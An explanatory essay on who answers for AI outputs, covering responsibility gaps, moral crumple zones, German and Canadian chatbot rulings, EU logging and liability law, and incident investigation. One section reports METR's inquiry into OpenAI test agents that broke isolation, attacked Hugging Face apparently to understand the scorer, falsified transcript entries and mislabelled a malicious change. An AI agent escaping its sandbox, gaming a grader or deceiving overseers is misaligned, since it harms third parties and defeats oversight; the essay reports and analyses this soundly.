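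A rerun also tests only the software. The engineer can show that the applicant would have scored 14% without the late payments, but not that the loan officer who signed the refusal would have approved her. The officer might have lent to her at 40% on another day, or refused her at 14% because of something else in the file.

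## Who answers for the output

Even if an engineer can show exactly why the lender's model returned 38%, the applicant still would not know who has to do anything about it. Calling a person "responsible" for an outcome can mean that they caused it, are to blame for it, are legally liable for it, or are obliged to explain and repair it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A lender that tells an applicant "the credit bureau caused this" may be right and still owe her a new decision.

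### One refusal and four parties

Suppose a credit bureau mixes up two people with the same name and adds a second missed payment to an applicant's file. A month earlier, the developer had raised the weight of each missed payment in the lender's formula from 0.4 to 0.8. The estimate comes out at 38%, above the lender's 25% limit, and the loan officer approves the refusal.

The estimate would have been 21%, and she would have got the loan, if her file had been correct or if the model had used the old weight, even with the false entry. She would also have got the loan if the lender had set its cutoff at 40% or if the officer had overridden the model. The bureau, the developer, the lender and the officer each supplied a but-for cause of the refusal.

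Blame requires a fault as well. The developer did nothing wrong. It raised the weight on missed payments because newer loans showed that they mattered more than it had thought, and it tested the change and told the lender. The bureau was careless to ignore the two people's different dates of birth. The officer had the applicant's bank statements and could have seen that she missed only one payment, but the lender allowed four minutes per file. Much of the blame for not reading the statements belongs to the managers who set that pace.

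Legal liability may not match blame. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, the credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate, so a careless bureau may owe the applicant damages. A careful bureau that made the same mistake would probably owe her nothing, although she would be just as badly off. The lender and the developer may also have agreed that one of them pays for certain errors, regardless of who makes them.

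The duty to explain and repair falls mainly on the lender, because it made the decision, the applicant knows its name, and it can reopen her file immediately. It has this duty even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The bureau has to correct its own record, because the lender can't do that.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

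1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what produced it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody fully controls or foresees what a learning system does, because it follows patterns it picked up from data rather than rules that someone wrote.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which meant that society would have to face the gap.

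The first premise is plausible for blame, but it is false for liability and for the duty to repair. An employer must usually pay when one of its drivers causes an accident at work, even if the employer wasn't in the van and didn't foresee the accident. Responsibility can also come with a role, as in Hart's example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for his passengers' safety. The lender could likewise make its head of lending answerable for every refusal, even if she didn't understand the model. She would have to ensure that someone reopened the applicant's file, but it would be unfair to punish her for a mistake that reasonable care could not have prevented.

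The second premise is true of individual outputs. Nobody at the lender can say which of next year's refusals will be mistakes, but the managers can foresee that some will be, and they can often estimate roughly how many by testing the model. They could also have foreseen problems with using a model fitted to permanent employees to assess fruit pickers. Critics of Matthias therefore hold responsible whoever chose to deploy the system, because they knew or should have known that it would sometimes go wrong and could have waited for better evidence. This argument is easier to make for the lender's model than for a machine that keeps learning in use, because the lender can test the exact version it will run.

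This reply doesn't fully close the gap. If the lender tested the model thoroughly and monitored it closely, and an unusual combination of facts still led to a wrong refusal, the choice to deploy was reasonable and nobody deserves blame. Ordinary accidents can leave the same gap. A careful driver may hit a child who runs out from behind a bus, and we don't usually think someone has to be blamed.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replaced the single gap with four that have different causes. Matthias's gap is closest to their *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, people who act on a system's output, such as a loan officer using a secret formula, can't explain their actions to those affected. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation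 from a public body, such as a benefits office that bought its software from a company. An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers and managers don't know what they are supposed to prevent, or can't prevent it. The farming branch would have this gap if nobody had told its manager that testing the model on seasonal workers was her job.

The gap looks more manageable when it is split into parts. A lender can tell a manager what her job is and make a developer disclose four numbers, and neither step requires anyone to foresee individual outputs.

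John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When two patients need the last ventilator, the doctors will fail one of them whatever they decide, and they may feel guilty for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare them some of that guilt, though Danaher accepts that delegation has drawbacks. The argument is hard to extend to lending, because refusing a loan is seldom a tragic choice and lenders have less admirable reasons for wanting to avoid responsibility. Even in the hospital, the argument justifies at most having no one to blame. The family of the patient who died could still expect the hospital to explain how the machine selected a patient and to check that it had the right data.

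### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Sometimes many people are responsible for an output, yet nobody answers for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Each person has some control and foresight, but the contributions are small or outsiders can't tell who made which. This differs from Matthias's gap, where nobody has enough control or foresight.

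In the first section's example, each firm blamed the next for a missed payment that no one could trace, which is a problem of many hands. Better records would have helped the applicant, as would a rule requiring one party to deal with her complaint and then letting it recover its costs from the others.

Without such a rule, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

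A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description fairly well. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two operators to one. The board criticised Uber for supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency.

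In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, so her case is a less clear example than some of Elish's. But a company that pays one person to watch a machine that rarely fails can expect her attention to drift, and Vasquez was the only one convicted of a crime. The loan officer with eighty files to clear by Friday is in a similar position. If the lender points to her signature whenever a refusal turns out to be wrong, her review mainly protects the lender.

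### Google's summaries of a Munich publisher

In 2026, a court in Munich had to decide who answers for false statements that no human had written. Google places "AI Overviews", summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. On 20 January, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

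The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the text, the publisher lured people into paid subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content, ignored letters, and changed names to make itself harder to identify. The overview also linked the publisher to other companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second overview, six days later, added that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many supposedly couldn't remember.

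Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected it to that business. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

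On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making eight claims about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) starts from a distinction in German law. An ordinary search engine is an "indirect interferer", which has to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation, while a "direct interferer" has caused the violation itself. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, but the judges classed it as a direct interferer.

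They treated the overviews as Google's own content mainly because the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They also considered the form of the overviews, in which the model had evaluated the search results in its own words, arranged the answer under its own headings and added advice.

The judges also relied on Google's control over the AI. Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine can't readily find out whether the pages it lists are true. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had exempted search engine operators from checking pages in advance because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges did not consider overviews necessary in the same way,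 since people can find their way with ordinary links.

At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people generally remain liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

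Their last main reason was that there might otherwise be nobody to answer for the claims. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that took some research to disprove could stay online.

The publisher lost on two points. The judges didn't consider the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector damaging enough to make Google prove it. They found the other claim, that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected payments in a disreputable way, in neither overview. But the first overview, as reproduced in the official German text, LG München I (2026), ends with almost exactly that claim.

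The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant quickly on sworn statements and documents without a full trial, and it awards no damages. Google had already stopped showing the disputed texts, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not given a binding undertaking and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again.

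Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Interim cases can't go to the Federal Court of Justice, so an appeal would end at the higher regional court in Munich. Other German courts can disagree with the ruling.

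### Other courts on whose statement it is

A regional court in Berlin disagreed within four days. On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume distributor's trademark claim over Google's AI summaries, which had named cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees such a summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google has no determining influence on what the summary contains, since that depends on what other people have published.

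*KI Flash* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, reconciles the rulings by how far each text went beyond its sources. The perfume summaries largely matched the search results below them, while the Munich ones contained invented connections. The legal questions also differed, because the issue under trademark law was whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. These differences may explain the outcomes, but not what the judges wrote about control over the same feature. The Munich judges meant control over the system, while the Berlin judges meant control over the content of a particular answer.

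The Higher Regional Court of Hamm had already faced that choice on 12 May, in a case about a cosmetic clinic's chatbot. When asked, the chatbot said that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In two further answers it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's defence was very close to Matthias's argument. The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answers. It also said it had no reason to expect the mistake, because an outside company had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications.

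None of this helped the clinic. After the complaint, it had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for "medical specialist". The judges took this as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, and held that the chatbot's opaque workings made no legal difference. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which the Federal Court of Justice had treated as the conduct of the company behind it. They also allowed an appeal to that court, which could therefore rule on the question in this case, though not in Google's.

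Two earlier decisions are consistent with those in Munich and Hamm. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In September 2025, surgeons lost a case in Frankfurt over a Google AI Overview because the court didn't find the text false when read as a whole. But the court accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

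The best-known case outside Germany is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also asked why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The Munich judges made a similar point about Google's links.

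Moffatt won on negligence, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The Munich judges did not have to make such a finding. Some legislators want to exclude Air Canada's argument. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault.

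### Control without foresight

These courts decided who was responsible for the output without finding out why the model produced it. Nobody in Munich explained how the model came to merge two businesses, and the judges didn't need to know. They compared the overview with the linked pages and saw that the connection wasn't there. This is a considerable advantage for anyone harmed by a language model, because the causes of a single answer are hard to trace. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a board doesn't have to understand every output to be accountable for it.

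But a company can control a system without being able to foresee everything it produces. Google's engineers can change the model, yet nobody there chose to accuse the publisher or could have known that this search would produce the accusation. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker doubts that a summary should count as the provider's own statement just because it is written in natural language. The firm warns that such liability could lead companies to suppress too much. To be safe, Google might stop answering questions about scams, and people would then miss warnings about businesses that do cheat their customers.

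The lack of foresight is a good reason not to blame Google for the first overview, but a weak reason to let the overview stand. An injunction governs future conduct and, as LG München I notes, doesn't require fault under German law. Damages usually do, so foresight would matter much more if the publisher sued for lost sales. Google had also received a complaint about this error by 10 February. The judges considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but left the question open because the publisher had made one.

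Google could also foresee errors of this kind, if not this particular one. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis that found 91% of AI Overviews correct, which at Google's scale still leaves millions of wrong answers every hour. A company that releases a product with this error rate can budget for complaints and corrections, whereas the publisher could do nothing to prevent the harm.

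Holding someone responsible for an AI's errors doesn't ensure a good fix. The Hamm clinic's filter stopped the false claims by blocking a word, though no one had established their cause. The clinic's website had also advertised doctors who really were specialists, and patients presumably can't learn about them from the chatbot any more.

The approach is also harder to apply to the lender. The publisher could show that it had no connection with the dubious business, and the clinic admitted that its directors weren't specialists. An applicant can't show in the same way that a 38% chance of default is false, because that figure is compatible with both repayment and default. She can only dispute the facts behind the number, and only if somebody kept a record of them.

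## Logs, incident investigations and rules of proof

The applicant needs a record of what the lender's software received on the day it scored her in order to trace her second missed payment. Legislators can make companies keep such records and can send independent investigators to read them. Some causes will still be unknown, so the law also needs a rule about who bears the loss in those cases.

### What companies have to record

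Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice risks and significant changes, and monitor the system in use. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control (Articles 19 and 26) for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. For a credit model, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

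The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. A lender that recorded only the time and the score might comply, unless technical standards require more, but it couldn't reconstruct how it reached a refusal.

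Six months is also short. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling her the decision. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, was still in court after more than five years.

To reconstruct the refusal of the applicant with the 38% estimate, an auditor would need:

- *The input:* two missed payments, 40% of income going on debt and five years in the job, each with its source and the time the lender received it.
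- *The model version:* the formula in force that day, with 0.8 per missed payment rather than the earlier 0.4, and the code that prepared the inputs.
- *The settings:* the 25% cutoff and, for a language model, its standing instructions and the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words.
- *Retrieved material:* the credit file and any policy page as they read at that moment. A link isn't enough, because the page may change.
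- *The output:* 38%, before rounding.
- *The human action:* who signed the refusal, which documents that officer opened, and any reason for following or overriding the estimate.

With all this, the auditor can rerun the formula and should get 38% again. A language model may give a different answer on the second run, or its vendor may have withdrawn that version, so the lender has to save the original text as well.

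The log would show that the entry for the second missed payment came from the credit bureau's file of a certain date, but not whether the payment was really missed. The bureau would need its own log to show where it got the entry.

### Flight recorders for machines

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder would continuously log what the system sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out why the system behaved as it did.

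A flight recorder is useful partly because it survives the crash and the pilots can't rewrite its flight data. AI logs need similar protection, since an AI agent with access to a company's computers may be able to alter its own log. The company can reduce this risk by writing the log to a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

Storing a scoring model's logs costs almost nothing. If the record of each application takes up 5 kilobytes, 100,000 records fit in half a gigabyte. Keeping every old version of the model and its supporting software in working order costs more. For AI agents that work for days, the main expense may be reading the logs.

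Privacy is a harder problem, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a loan refusal also contains a second copy of the applicant's finances. The GDPR forbids organisations to keep identifiable personal data for longer than they need it. The log also records the loan officer's behaviour at work. Aviation has a similar conflict over cockpit voice recordings. US law bars accident investigators from publishing the audio but lets them publish relevant parts of a transcript.

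The lender could encrypt the detailed logs, let only auditors and complaint handlers open them, and delete them once the deadline for bringing a claim has passed. Deleting them sooner would protect the applicant's privacy, but it could leave her without the evidence she needs to win.

### Incident reports and independent investigators

Article 73 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after the developer or deployer learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, and must inform the authorities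 before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

One mistaken loan refusal would hardly count as a serious incident, though systematic discrimination could. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and in the fruit pickers' case neither the lender nor the developer would know there was anything to report.

Article 73 leaves the first investigation to the company with the most to lose from it. In aviation, by contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board, which also investigated the fatal Uber crash, can subpoena records. It lets manufacturers help establish the facts but writes the analysis without them. Under international aviation rules, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason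 to withhold information.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016. The United States later created a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, under a 2021 executive order. It had no power to compel testimony or documents, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI would need a firmer legal basis.

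An AI incident board would also need a different way of choosing cases from the one used for plane crashes, which are obvious and rare enough for investigators to spend a year on each. A credit model makes thousands of small decisions, and its worst faults may show up only in statistics. Since the board couldn't investigate every refusal, it could choose cases by looking for patterns, such as a model refusing too many seasonal workers.

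### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

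According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI investigated the incident and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings. OpenAI also let in three independent researchers for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

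The investigators had far better records than most people who try to find out why an AI system did something. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and written reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

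Some evidence was missing or unreliable:

- On 6 July, after an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the internal system through which agents had been communicating. This was a sensible repair, but it erased the earlier messages.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
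- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't run it again.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the exercises. Many exercises were impossible to solve as intended. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

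This differs from the first public account, in which OpenAI reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would stop agents seeking the answers, but might do little about agents looking for ways to fool the scorer.

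METR's conclusion relies partly on AI-generated labels that it had no time to check carefully. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI, which they used to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

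GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the sorting, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had put a misleading description on a malicious file change, and the AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that even the first had been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

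Many agents wrote that they were outside their assigned task, which is strong evidence that they often knew it. The ranking of their motives is more tentative because it depends on written reasoning, which can omit what influenced a model. One check would be to tell new agents that nobody will read their transcripts and see whether they still attack, but that would require running the model, which has been deactivated.

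METR's inquiry also left out most of what a court would need to assign responsibility. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, none of the removed information was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment other than about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. It admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

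One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, by law if necessary. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Companies can still refuse outside investigators access unless a law requires it.

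### California's suit and what OpenAI could foresee

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and is therefore a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices.

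The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, and the state has some evidence that OpenAI could, even though probably nobody could have predicted that agents would attack this company on that weekend in July. According to METR's report, OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June, agents had also gained administrator access to an internal system. The AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents".

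OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a poor defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab has identified. It may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

The suit also illustrates why aviation separates investigations from lawsuits. Boone reports that Bonta draws on OpenAI's own publications, including one about agents that could disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. Under a rule like aviation's, courts could use the underlying records but not the investigators' analysis. A company could then cooperate with investigators without helping to produce an analysis that plaintiffs could use against it, and the people it harmed would still have evidence.

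### An injured patient under the Product Liability Directive

Even a good investigation can fail to find a cause. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets new EU rules for some of these cases. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

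Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for tumours in lung scans. The program marks a patient's scan as clear, her doctor relies on that result, and six months later she has advanced cancer.

Software counts as a product, whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer counts as its manufacturer. The patient can therefore claim against the developer without proving that anyone there was careless. A chatbot that gives her bad medical advice would be a harder case, because the preamble says that information isn't a product and doesn't explain how this applies to text that a program generates.

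*Disclosure.* She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a statement from two radiologists who can see the tumour on the old scan. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the material in a form she can understand. But the hospital may hold the logs, and if she is suing only the developer, her access to them depends on national law.

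A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, since even an excellent program will miss some. But the court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the program breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, such as the program reporting a blank image as a healthy lung. The presumption also applies if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, which gives developers a good reason to include one.

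She may also be able to use the program's record with other patients. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat pacemakers as defective because their product group failed significantly more often than normal. Nobody had to prove that a particular patient's pacemaker was faulty. Every copy of a software version is the same, so an unusually high miss rate in tests could help her in the same way.

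Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes a causal link between the defect and her harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. A missed tumour, for example, typically leads to late treatment.

A claimant may still face excessive difficulty in proving her case after disclosure because it is too complex. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that whatever she can't prove is at least likely. The European Union's legislators give machine learning as an example of complex technology in the preamble, and add that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that she faces such difficulty.

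The lower standard can change the outcome of a case. Suppose 20% of patients with such a tumour suffer lasting harm after prompt treatment, and 60% after a six-month delay. Of every 60 patients harmed after a delay, about 40 would have escaped harm with prompt treatment, so there is a two-thirds chance that the delay caused this patient's harm. A court that demands a high degree of probability could find this too low, but it fits the word "likely" well. The directive doesn't define "likely" numerically, and national courts may differ.

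The developer can contest every presumption. It might use its logs to show that the hospital had loaded another patient's scan, or prove that the tumour was too small for any method to detect. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't reduce its liability by blaming the doctor who trusted the result. If it still controlled the software, it also can't simply plead that a learning system developed the fault later. The legislators state that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. For injuries like this patient's, that removes much of the legal force of the responsibility gap.

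The logging rules don't fit these claims very well. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the patient has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The outer limit is normally ten years. If the developer has lawfully deleted the logs before she sues, it has nothing to disclose, so she can't rely on its failure to disclose them.

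### The refused borrower

This directive doesn't help the applicant who was wrongly said to have missed a payment. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data, except data used for any professional purpose. Pure financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy don't by themselves create a claim. If she had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, the extra cost is a pure financial loss, so she can't recover it under the directive even if the lender clearly made a mistake.

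She may do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which compensates people for financial and other harm from a breach of data protection law. If the credit bureau mixed up two people, she can argue that it broke its duty to keep personal data accurate. She must prove the breach, her loss and the link between them. The bureau avoids liability only if it shows it was not in any way responsible.

The fruit picker is worse off, because her data were accurate. To get compensation for the lender's failure to test the model on seasonal workers, she would probably have to prove fault under national law, and some countries rarely compensate pure financial loss outside a contract.

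### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have applied to any damage that national law compensates, including financial loss. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to preserve and disclose evidence, even before the injured person sued. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

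The proposal also addressed the difficulty of linking a person's fault to a model's output. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach probably influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, though the defendant could have tried to rebut the presumption.

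Under the proposal, a deployer was at fault if it ignored the instructions for a high-risk system or gave the system data irrelevant to its intended purpose. If the instructions had restricted the model to permanent employees, the fruit picker could have relied on the deployer's breach without showing how the model arrived at 30%.

But the preamble to the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that people can trace such harm to the human. The lender would have pointed to the loan officer's signature, and the fruit picker might have lost her claim because of a review that had no effect on the decision.

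The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied for the centre-right that the Act is already a full rulebook and Europe needs less regulation.

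The split doesn't follow party lines neatly. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

Kokalari's argument is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, since companies have yet to apply parts of the AI Act and nobody knows how well those parts will work. But the Act doesn't provide compensation. The authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules, but anyone it harmed still has to find another law to sue under. The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill the gap van Sparrentak describes either. It covers only products on the market or in service, and only natural persons can claim under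 it, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't use it.

Reviving the old text would still leave gaps. National law would decide which losses count, and the exclusion for human decisions would favour a lender whose officers sign off on every decision. A new proposal could drop that exclusion, or at least require the lender to show that the officer actually reviewed the case.

### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

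Lawmakers could also change what a claimant has to prove. The main options differ most when nobody can find out why the system failed:

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | If the reason for the failure stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, harm, and that the carelessness caused the harm | She usually loses |
| Liability for defective products | A defect, harm, and that the defect caused the harm, with help from presumptions | She can win if the court presumes what is missing |
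| Strict liability for using a system | Harm, and that the system caused it | She can win, since she need not show what went wrong |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Whatever the underlying rule requires | The same as under that rule, but an insurer pays if she wins |

Under strict liability, the lung patient would only have to show that the program's reading delayed her treatment and that the delay harmed her. The hospital would pay even if the program was excellent. Supporters argue that the hospital chose the program, can monitor it and can spread the cost over all its patients, while she can do none of this. The hospital would also have a motive to find the cause of each mistake, because it would have to pay whatever the cause was.

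Strict liability for a program's errors can penalise the safer choice. Suppose radiologists miss eight of every 100 tumours, two of them through carelessness, while the program misses five. A hospital that must pay for every miss by the program but only for careless misses by its staff would pay for five cases with the program and two with the radiologists. It would save money by keeping the radiologists, but three more of every 100 tumours would go undetected. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the same rule to both.

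Strict liability works for refused borrowers only if the law first defines which refusals count as harm. A lender can't owe damages to everyone it turns down, but it could owe them to applicants it refused because of a false record, which they could prove with the right logs.

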